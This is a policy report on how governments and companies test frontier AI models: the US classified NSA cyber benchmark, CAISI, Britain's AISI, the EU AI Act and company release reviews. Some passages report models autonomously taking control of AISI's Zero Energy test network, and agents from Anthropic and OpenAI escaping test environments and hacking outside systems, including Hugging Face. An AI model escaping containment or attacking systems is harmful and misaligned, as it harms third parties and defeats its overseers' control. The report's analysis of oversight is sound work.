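On 9 June 2026 *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. The story, relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, identified National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials. CAISI was expected to continue testing models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

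The reported motive was fear that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Secrecy makes sense for details that would help an attacker, and perhaps for most results on unreleased models. It is harder to justify for summary scores on a public model, because attackers can try the model themselves.

Publishing findings also has benefits. In a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, Republican Senator Ted Budd (2026) argued that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. He asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

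CAISI published the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports in July, so the pause was either short or incomplete. Officials may have lifted it or made an exception for Chinese models. On 5 December, the Kimi K3 report was still the latest model evaluation in NIST's news list.

Khanna (2026) also raised the concern that CAISI had stopped publishing results on Chinese propaganda and censorship. CAISI's 2025 report found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models. The June instruction can't fully explain this change, because the V4 Pro report in May contained no such results.

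### What CAISI does now

The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre does seem to have published no model evaluations since July, but it still publishes guidance. One recent document covers how to prepare for and respond to incidents during training and testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated 24 November, invites comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for uplift studies.

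The centre also helps other organisations build tests. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale developed it with the centre and tried it on roughly 30 models. On average, the models were correct about half the time, and the best reached about 67%. Models often identified a possible harmful use for a question but still answered it.

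Scale presents DualChem partly as a way to study how much a model helps novices, but a question set can't measure this directly. DualChem is more useful as a cheap first test, particularly because Scale keeps the questions private.

### Moving closer to the White House

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since run the centre as acting director.

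The White House has become more involved. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. A White House official said the move was necessary because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

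Supporters think the move could bring the centre more influence and money. It needs both. Its findings are also more likely to affect a release if the people negotiating with developers hear them early. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry.

The critics' fear is reasonable even if nobody has altered a result, because Cairncross reportedly helped stop the public reports and would now also supervise some of the people who write them. The centre could make interference easier to detect if, after each model's release, it published when it tested the model, which risks it tested for and what access it had. None of this information would help an attacker, and Congress could then ask why a particular result was missing.

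## The classified benchmark in the United States

The government's classified tests of models' hacking ability are separate from CAISI's unclassified tests. They now come under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and which gives the NSA the leading role. Officials decide in secret which models are capable enough to be a concern, then ask the developers for early access.

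### Section 3, clause by clause

The part of the White House order that deals with frontier models is Section 3, which has three subsections.

Subsection (a) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" for models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not otherwise define that term or specify whether agencies should test a model with its safeguards on or off. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see its own model's result.

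The subsection ends by assigning "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, and readers disagree about which determination that is. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a law firm summary, takes it to mean deciding which models are covered. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the director both sets the threshold and applies it. Senator Budd read it as the power to decide when developers see the assessments. Grammatically, the phrase most naturally refers to setting the threshold, though most accounts of the process assume that the director also designates individual models. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Defense Department officials, but doesn't need their agreement.

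Subsection (b) calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model under development qualifies as covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". Developers can also help the government choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The public may have to wait longer than the 30 days that news reports often describe as the wait before release, because the order sets no limit on the period when only partners have the model.

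Under subsection (c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Officials therefore can't use Section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but this is weaker than a ban on licensing because Section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws. Just Security, a legal journal, argued that courts would quickly stop any licensing scheme without a plausible basis in statute.

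### An invented model

Suppose a company called Larkfield is developing Heron, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Larkfield has joined the voluntary framework and has seen its terms.

| Step | What Larkfield knows | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield asks whether Heron qualifies | The framework's terms, but perhaps not the threshold | That a framework exists |
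| Agencies run the classified benchmark | Heron's result, if officials choose to share it | Nothing |
| The NSA's director designates Heron | The designation, but perhaps not the reasons | Nothing |
| The government has access for up to 30 days | How officials must protect the model, but perhaps not what they find | Nothing, unless Larkfield announces it |
| Larkfield and the government choose partners | The partners' names | Nothing, unless Larkfield or a partner announces it |
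| Larkfield releases Heron to everyone | Whatever officials and partners have told it | The model and its system card, but perhaps not that it was covered |

If Heron is ready on 1 March and the government uses all 30 days, the partners get it on 31 March. Larkfield then chooses the date of the public release.

A mistake in the benchmark would be hard to correct. Larkfield's engineers probably can't see the records that would explain why Heron scored too low, and the order gives Larkfield no way to appeal a score that is too high. Under Section 5, the order creates no rights enforceable in court, although Larkfield might be able to sue under another law.

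Larkfield could also stay out of the framework, but the NSA could still test Heron once it was on sale. Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, complained that developers can refuse to join the programme but can't refuse the label, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). He is right about the text, since subsection (a) isn't limited to companies that volunteer. But the order attaches no penalty to the label, so its effect depends on how officials and customers use it.

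### The export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order and before the benchmark was due, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from distributing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to foreign nationals. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers.

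Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with some cyber tasks. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The firm described the action as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review. Anthropic restored access the next day.

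Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. The decision also came after release, when customers were already relying on the models. This is a good argument for a benchmark but little evidence of how well the NSA's will work, since the agencies had until August to create it.

Even a finished benchmark might not have resolved officials' concern that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 was the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026), so a test of underlying capability would probably have given both models similar scores without showing whether Fable 5's safeguards were good enough.

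### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners, and it told the government which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" when he announced it. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) described the partners as vetted by the federal government and attributed the change to pressure from the administration.

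On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI released the models publicly that month.

The sequence resembled the one in Section 3, with partners receiving the model before the public did. But officials had not finished the framework, so OpenAI could not have been following its final terms.

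### The August framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline but declined to describe its contents. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and many observers had expected to see details. The official said that the government didn't have to "broadcast them to everyone" just because they were unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day staff went over the document with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participants would receive the details.

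Some of the contents have leaked. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national-security risks, but defines neither condition clearly. Officials reportedly told companies to submit versions close to launch, which the government would hold in high-security environments, keeping detailed logs of who used them. Several agencies would share the review.

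OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented jointly on a draft. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that they asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, without government interference, and that the White House agreed. On 12 August, officials were still deciding what CISA and NIST would do, so the document may have been finished before the framework was ready to use.

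### The records request

Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It sued four agencies, but not the NSA, on 1 September (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

The first release contained 132 pages, nearly all redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in it except the names of two officials involved in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. The government still refused to produce the key documents, despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

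On 30 October the government listed 30 records and withheld all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarised the list:

| Record | Pages | Date in 2026 | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework | 7 | 31 July | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberation, presidential communications or legal advice |
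| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberation, presidential communications or legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners cleared for a covered model | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The earliest message about partners on this list dates from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework and one day before OpenAI's limited preview. The list doesn't name the model, so the message may have concerned another one, but officials were evidently already clearing partners. The government offered only one record on the scheme's legal authority, the draft order.

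The national-security exemption is also awkward for the government, because it protects properly classified information and the official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or only parts of it may be secret. If only parts are secret, a court could ask why the government can't release the rest. The government says it can't reasonably separate any of it for release.

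The most recent accounts of the dispute, from early November, describe the framework as unpublished, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by then. The White House has since set deadlines for a separate voluntary accord, under which companies will hire outside auditors. As of December 2026, outsiders' only sources on how the classified programme works are the order, some leaks and a list of withheld records.

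### How much has to be secret

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable rules for AI, objected that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, argues that secrecy invites corruption and hides avoidable mistakes. In its letter, the government claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

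The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions, because developers could train a model on published tasks, and a task based on a flaw in military software might teach an attacker about the flaw. Publishing the exact threshold might also reveal which attacks the NSA considers hard to stop, or let a developer keep a model's score just below the threshold.

Publishing a general description of the threshold is less dangerous than publishing the tests. OpenAI publishes the wording of its Critical cyber threshold, so readers know what kind of ability would cause concern without seeing a test. The NSA could do the same. Cooley contrasts the classified benchmark with the European Union's public criteria for classifying AI by risk.

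The case for secrecy is weakest for the procedure. Attackers would gain little from knowing how long a review lasts, who hears a complaint or what a company must do to take part, but smaller developers need this information to plan a release. The seven-page framework may also contain sensitive details, but the government could publish the procedural rules separately.

The case for withholding the partners' names is stronger, because a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would also be useful to thieves. The Federation of American Scientists suggests instead publishing the criteria for choosing partners, based on what the organisations do. That would address a gap in the order. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a model before an election and refusing its opponent. This would be hard to reconcile with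 the order's aim of protecting infrastructure, but no criteria in the order clearly rule it out, and the party refused access might never find out.

Published criteria would also help ordinary applicants. The government says the partners' names come from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence. If developers mainly propose their existing customers, they may leave out the rural hospitals and local utilities that the order mentions elsewhere.

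### Whether the NSA should set and apply the standard

Intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should test models before Trump signed the order, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The argument for the NSA is that its cleared experts and secret intelligence help it judge whether a model's discovery is new to attackers or only to the public. A civilian office without that intelligence would have to rely on the NSA for part of this judgment.

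But the NSA also wants to use the models. On 27 August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* notes that "access" could mean using a company's service, running a model on government computers or using one to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba didn't say whether any developer had provided an unreleased model. The same article cites a *New York Times* report that the NSA was already using a version of Mythos experimentally to test American military defences and to look for weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

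The NSA has a reason to set a low threshold, because more models would then count as covered and it could ask for early access to more of them. There is no evidence that it has done so. But because the threshold and the results are both secret, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA chose the threshold out of caution or to gain early access to more models.

The order's consultation requirement is only a partial check. CISA and the White House can object, but the text of Section 3 doesn't let them overrule the director, and no independent expert has to see the test. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian-led body in charge, argues that oversight belongs in an agency that the public can question. A civilian agency could publish the rules and hear complaints while the NSA ran the classified tests. Independent review by a federally funded research centre would also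 help catch technical errors.

### How voluntary the programme is

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that the administration has created a licensing system in all but name through the combined effect of the order, the export controls, the limited launch of GPT-5.6 and the secret framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, also used the phrase "de facto licensing regime".

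The text of the order doesn't support this description, because a developer can refuse to submit a model without violating Section 3. But Commerce showed that it could remove a model from the market under other powers, and OpenAI accepted a delay two weeks later. Whether OpenAI's agreement was truly voluntary depends on what it expected to happen if it refused, and its public statements don't settle that.

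There is some evidence on the other side. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in April, before the order existed, so developers sometimes have their own reasons to start with trusted partners. Conner also accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Both June episodes came before the final framework, which could have made such interventions more predictable if the government had published it.

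"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, because OpenAI waited for approval before its broad launch. The term less clearly fits the programme as a whole. To show that it does, critics would need evidence that officials routinely decide when covered models can go on sale. The messages about partners, which continued until at least 17 September, show only that officials approved early recipients. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in October, describes even the list of covered models as still unknown.

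A more open system could still let the government act quickly. Conner wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, with public disclosure and court review. Developers would then know what could happen if they refused a request, and who could overrule the officials.

### Speed

An earlier draft of the order proposed 90 days of government access. Trump abandoned it hours before a planned signing in May, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, welcomed the change to 30 days, because developers could now take part "without delaying new model releases".

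He is only partly right. A company could have its model reviewed while it finished other work, but officials have reportedly asked for versions close to launch. If the model is ready to sell, the review delays it unless the company had planned a similar pause anyway.

Whether the delay is 30 or 90 days still makes a large difference to competition. CAISI put the Chinese model GLM-5.2 about four months behind the leading American models in cyber capability. A 90-day delay would use up about three months of that lead, and a 30-day delay about one month.

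The order's time limit also leaves little room for thorough testing. It is close to the four-week minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend for even the lowest of their access levels. Officials could use the time better if they prepared the tests in advance and developers provided earlier versions of their models for practice.

### What a cyber benchmark misses

Section 3 covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could give expert help with biological weapons and still fall below the NSA's threshold. Cyber is a sensible place to start because testers can check the results safely and the NSA knows the field. CAISI and the TRAINS taskforce can test for other dangers, but the order gives developers no equivalent route for sharing a model that is dangerous only in biology. The Congressional Research Service warned that narrow criteria or developers' refusal to take part could leave gaps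 in coverage.

The framework also leaves out open-weight models, although the order makes no such exception. Officials told companies this on the day National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross called for the world to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The omission matters less for Chinese models, since their developers were unlikely to volunteer. As the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer put it in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), this "was never going to be the right tool" for them. The NSA, like CAISI, can also test downloadable models without the developers' help.

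The omission is harder to defend for American open-weight models. Nobody can recall them after release, so the best time to find a problem is in the weeks before. Some developers of open models also fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

The order may also miss models that a company never plans to sell, such as OpenAI's research model in the Hugging Face attack. A developer can ask for an assessment of any model under development, but the 30 days of access are tied to a planned release. Nolan's sources suggest that the framework limits employees' use of a model during the government's review, which would reduce the risk for those weeks. This limit would not have affected the research model, because OpenAI had no reason to submit it.

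## Programmes in Britain, the European Union and elsewhere

Britain's AISI is much better funded than its American counterpart, CAISI, but both depend on developers' cooperation. The European Union has imposed legal duties on developers, although its regulator is still acquiring the expertise to test their models.

### Britain's institute

No act of Parliament gives AISI power over developers, so it can't demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone. Companies let it test unreleased models voluntarily. Ministers set it up in 2023 within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where it remained in June 2026. It is now part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments. The move may give its warnings more weight within government, but testing is still voluntary.

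As of June, the AI Security Institute had £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion, so it can build its own tests.

In its job advertisements, AISI requires a basic check of identity, right to work and criminal record, and strongly prefers candidates who could pass a counter-terrorist check. Some posts need a higher clearance. Most of AISI's published work involves no state secrets, so it can recruit AI researchers without making them wait many months for Developed Vetting.

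The institute has close links with the security agencies. Its interim director in June was a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises on the institute's cyber tests. When the government gave the institute its present name in February 2025, it also announced work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and a joint team with the Home Office on criminal misuse. GCHQ has the same conflict of interest as the NSA, but AISI is a separate body and publishes some of its results, so outsiders can check more than they can with the NSA's benchmark.

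AISI's access to models depends on agreements that companies can abandon. The British government signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, neither legally binding, and AISI has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. The published memorandums don't specify how far ahead of a release a company must provide a model.

AISI gives away much of its software, including Inspect, a widely used tool for running evaluations. It publishes some results on named models and others only as trends. Because it doesn't publish a full list of the models it has tested, its silence about a model could mean that AISI found nothing, found something too sensitive to publish or never had access.

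### The Zero Energy test

After Claude Mythos Preview beat a small, weakly defended simulated network in April 2026, AISI built harder ones. On 1 December it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no deliberate weakness for models to find. The testers told each model to take control of the research part of the network and gave it no further help.

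| Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which would be unlikely if its true success rate in these conditions were below about 78%.

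AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't apply to the public versions. The network had automated protection but no active defenders. A good security team at a real company might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack.

The models also started with more access than AISI intended. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a configuration error let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. Because they could skip that stage of the attack, nobody knows how often they would have succeeded if they had needed to complete it.

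Other differences make the result hard to apply to a particular company. The network was small and had no real users, cloud services or neglected old machines. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September onwards. Some of these differences helped the models, but neglected machines might have given them an easier way in. A human attacker guiding the model, or a better set-up, could also have improved the results, but AISI tested neither.

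AISI says the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its Critical cyber threshold. The results are better evidence for the threshold's second condition, novel attacks on hardened targets, than for its first, working exploits in many real systems. The models had only a general goal, and AISI saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in its earlier networks. But AISI tested them on only one simulated network, and the configuration error made it less hardened than its designers had planned.

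Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, said the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". The network took five months' work and lasted for one round of testing. AISI could still learn more from it by correcting the error and adding defenders. At the median cost per run, another 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would take about $2,000 of computing, far less than building another network.

The NCSC used AISI's results to warn organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack. It could hardly have given such a specific warning if the results had been classified.

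### The European Union's legal duties

The EU's AI Act applies special rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can add other models. The amount of computing is a crude measure of danger, but a company knows it early. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the limit.

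Providers must test these models (including by red teaming), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

The act doesn't explain how to test a model. Most of the detail is in the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives companies a recognised way to show they are meeting their legal duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties and must demonstrate some other way of meeting them.

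For a new model, a company that follows the safety chapter has to:

1. Identify the systemic risks and state which levels of risk it would accept.
2. Test the model with enough elicitation to match what a realistic misuser could achieve, and guard against the model underperforming on purpose.
3. Bring in qualified, independent outside evaluators as well as its own testers.
4. Send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report explaining why the risk is acceptable. This is normally due before the company puts the model on the European market.
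5. Keep monitoring the model and report serious incidents. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

The third step has two exceptions. A company can do without outside evaluators if the new model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if the company started looking early and still can't find qualified evaluators. Qualified evaluators are scarce, but a company could also offer too little money or access and then report that nobody suitable had applied. The AI Office should therefore ask to see the terms of the offer as well as the list of applicants.

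This process does not require the AI Office to approve a release. A company submits its report and can go ahead, as it can in Britain or the United States, but what the regulator can do afterwards differs.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and obtain access to a model, including its source code, to test it. It can also order a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. As The Next Web reported in August, fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

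The AI Office needs people who can test models for weapons knowledge or hacking ability if it is to use its testing power well. The act lets it appoint independent experts, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help. Separate contracts covered CBRN risks, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, wider social risks and software for testing agents. Buying expertise is faster than building another AISI, but €9 million is far less than AISI receives in a year. Many of the best evaluators also work for developers, so the AI Office will have to check that contractors aren't assessing developers they also work for.

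The first major use of these powers may concern accidents during testing. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, including Hugging Face's in OpenAI's case. The Commission had reportedly asked both companies by mid-October how they contained and tested their models.

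### The disputed research exemption

Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over such accidents, The Next Web reported in October. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. It separately exempts models developed and used only for scientific research. A model that escapes during an internal test would seem to be exempt.

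Article 55 is the best answer to this argument. It requires providers to assess and reduce the systemic risks that may come from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything a company did before release were exempt.

In the Hugging Face incident, whether the act applied may depend on the model. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the attack, so it has a strong case that the act didn't cover that model. That case would be harder to make for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public the same month. The Commission might then have to establish which model did what, and whether GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market at the time.

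The general exemption in Article 2 also doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the act defines as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The agents did reach the real world, but OpenAI intended a simulation, so their accidental escape doesn't fit the definition well.

A reasonable compromise would be to exempt experiments but hold the provider of any model that reaches the market responsible for containing it during development. The Court of Justice of the European Union could still adopt a narrower reading, under which the Commission could recall a model the day after its release but could not act on a badly contained test the day before release, when the model might have had no safeguards.

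### China

China already requires companies to test many chatbots before launch, but the tests mainly check what the chatbots say. Under rules from 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities if its public service could influence opinion or mobilise people. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from incitement against the state to discrimination and breaches of privacy.

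These tests measure whether a model produces forbidden content, so they reveal little about dangerous capability.

Chinese official guidance has since moved closer to the Western frameworks. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, warns about loss of control and about models spreading knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it doesn't require testing for either.

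In China, research institutes do most of the published work on dangerous capabilities. In February 2025 several of them, including Tsinghua University and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in talks with foreign safety institutes. The association is a network without a central government laboratory like AISI.

The Shanghai laboratory tested a range of Chinese and foreign models and reported in July 2025 that none had crossed its "red lines", which mark intolerable risk. None had crossed even the lower "yellow line" for cyber offence, but that result is now badly out of date. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line. Its wording on biology is more useful than the cyber result, because the laboratory admits that its tests could not settle the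 question.

### Japan, Singapore and the international network

Most national institutes are much smaller than AISI and concentrate on methods. Japan's institute, founded in February 2024 within a government technology agency, publishes guides to evaluation and red teaming for companies. Singapore's institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, has specialised in running tests with other countries.

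These institutes work together through a network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The original members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the title.

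The network has carried out three joint exercises:

- In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to see why different teams got different scores from the same model.
- In early 2025 members tested two models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and automated judges made enough mistakes that people still had to check their marks.
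- In mid-2025 they tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity.

These exercises were mainly rehearsals, in which institutes learned how the choice of language, settings or judge affects a score. None aimed to decide whether a new model was safe to release. The rehearsals are worth doing because two governments that disagree about a dangerous model will find it hard to resolve the disagreement if neither knows whether the model or the test caused it. But rehearsals with older public models can't show whether the institutes could agree on a result in the few weeks before a major release.

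### What can cross a border

Institutes can easily share methods and public results. Any of them can install Inspect, read AISI's report on Zero Energy, or download an open-weight model and repeat a test. Joint exercises have relied largely on open-weight models because each member can run them on its own computers. The British and American institutes could also assess Kimi K3 together without asking Moonshot for special access.

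With an unreleased model, the developer decides who may use it, and the developer's government may object. The American export controls of June 2026 showed that the US government could cut off foreigners' access even to models already on sale.

Classified findings are harder still to share. Britain and the United States have exchanged intelligence for decades, so the NSA could tell GCHQ about a dangerous result. But GCHQ might be unable to tell most of AISI's staff, who lack the clearance or the need-to-know. The AI Office is in a weaker position because it has no intelligence agency of its own and the EU's member states keep responsibility for national security. A European regulator could therefore decide whether to restrict a model without knowing what American officials had found in it.

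One way round this is to send the test instead of the model or the result. AISI could give CAISI a private set of questions, and CAISI could run them and return a score. But each copy of the questions increases the risk of a leak, and AISI's experts could not follow up on a strange answer.

### Who should test first

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

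Saskia Koopman's *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, published in the London newspaper City AM on 25 September 2026, described the request as a threat to Britain's prized early access. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before allies received the models, and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model" because the developers are American.

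Anthropic appeared to have complied. It had not given Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI, saying that access was initially limited to American organisations and that it was working with the government to include international partners. De Zoete acknowledged that AISI didn't have the model but said the institute still had strong relationships with all the leading developers. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, which doesn't necessarily contradict the official's account, since American agencies may have finished with Astra first.

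Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The White House replied to neither outlet.

The American argument has some merit for a model with exceptional hacking skills. Every additional group with access is another possible source of a leak, and a government will want to repair its own networks first. But AISI is an unlikely source of attacks on American networks, and Britain has networks to repair too. The United States also benefits from AISI's work because CAISI has so little money.

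The order of testing matters because time is short. If American agencies used all 30 days allowed under Executive Order 14409 and a company released its model soon afterwards, AISI might have only a few days to test it, or none. Testing in parallel would avoid this. The two governments could agree on security rules for the model and divide the tests between them, with each free to repeat any test whose result it doubted.

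On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, so American developers could again give AISI early access without defying the White House. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), relayed the report but had no immediate response from the companies or Trump's representatives. From 10 to 13 November, AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy before OpenAI released the model.

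Britain had therefore regained access to at least one American developer's models within about a month. But neither government has published a rule that would prevent another such request, and AISI would have no legal means of obtaining a model from a company that complied.

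## How a company reviews results and decides

Governments can test a model, and the European Commission can order a company to withdraw one, but the developer normally makes the first decision on whether to release it. Somebody at the company has to make that decision using scores, expert opinions and reports of accidents.

### Who writes, challenges and decides

Anthropic sets out the steps for its risk reports in the *Responsible Scaling Policy*:

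1. The company's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other employees look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually also asks outsiders it trusts.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, read the draft and the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead.
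4. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The board and the Trust therefore usually hear of a decision after the two executives have made it. They must approve a risk report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that rivals' models already pose. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not with each model. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks.

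At OpenAI, a committee of employees called the Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and recommends safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a deputy then makes the final decision. OpenAI's leaders also appoint the group's members. When the leaders accept a risk, OpenAI records the reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. This is good practice because staff know in advance what should make them reopen the decision.

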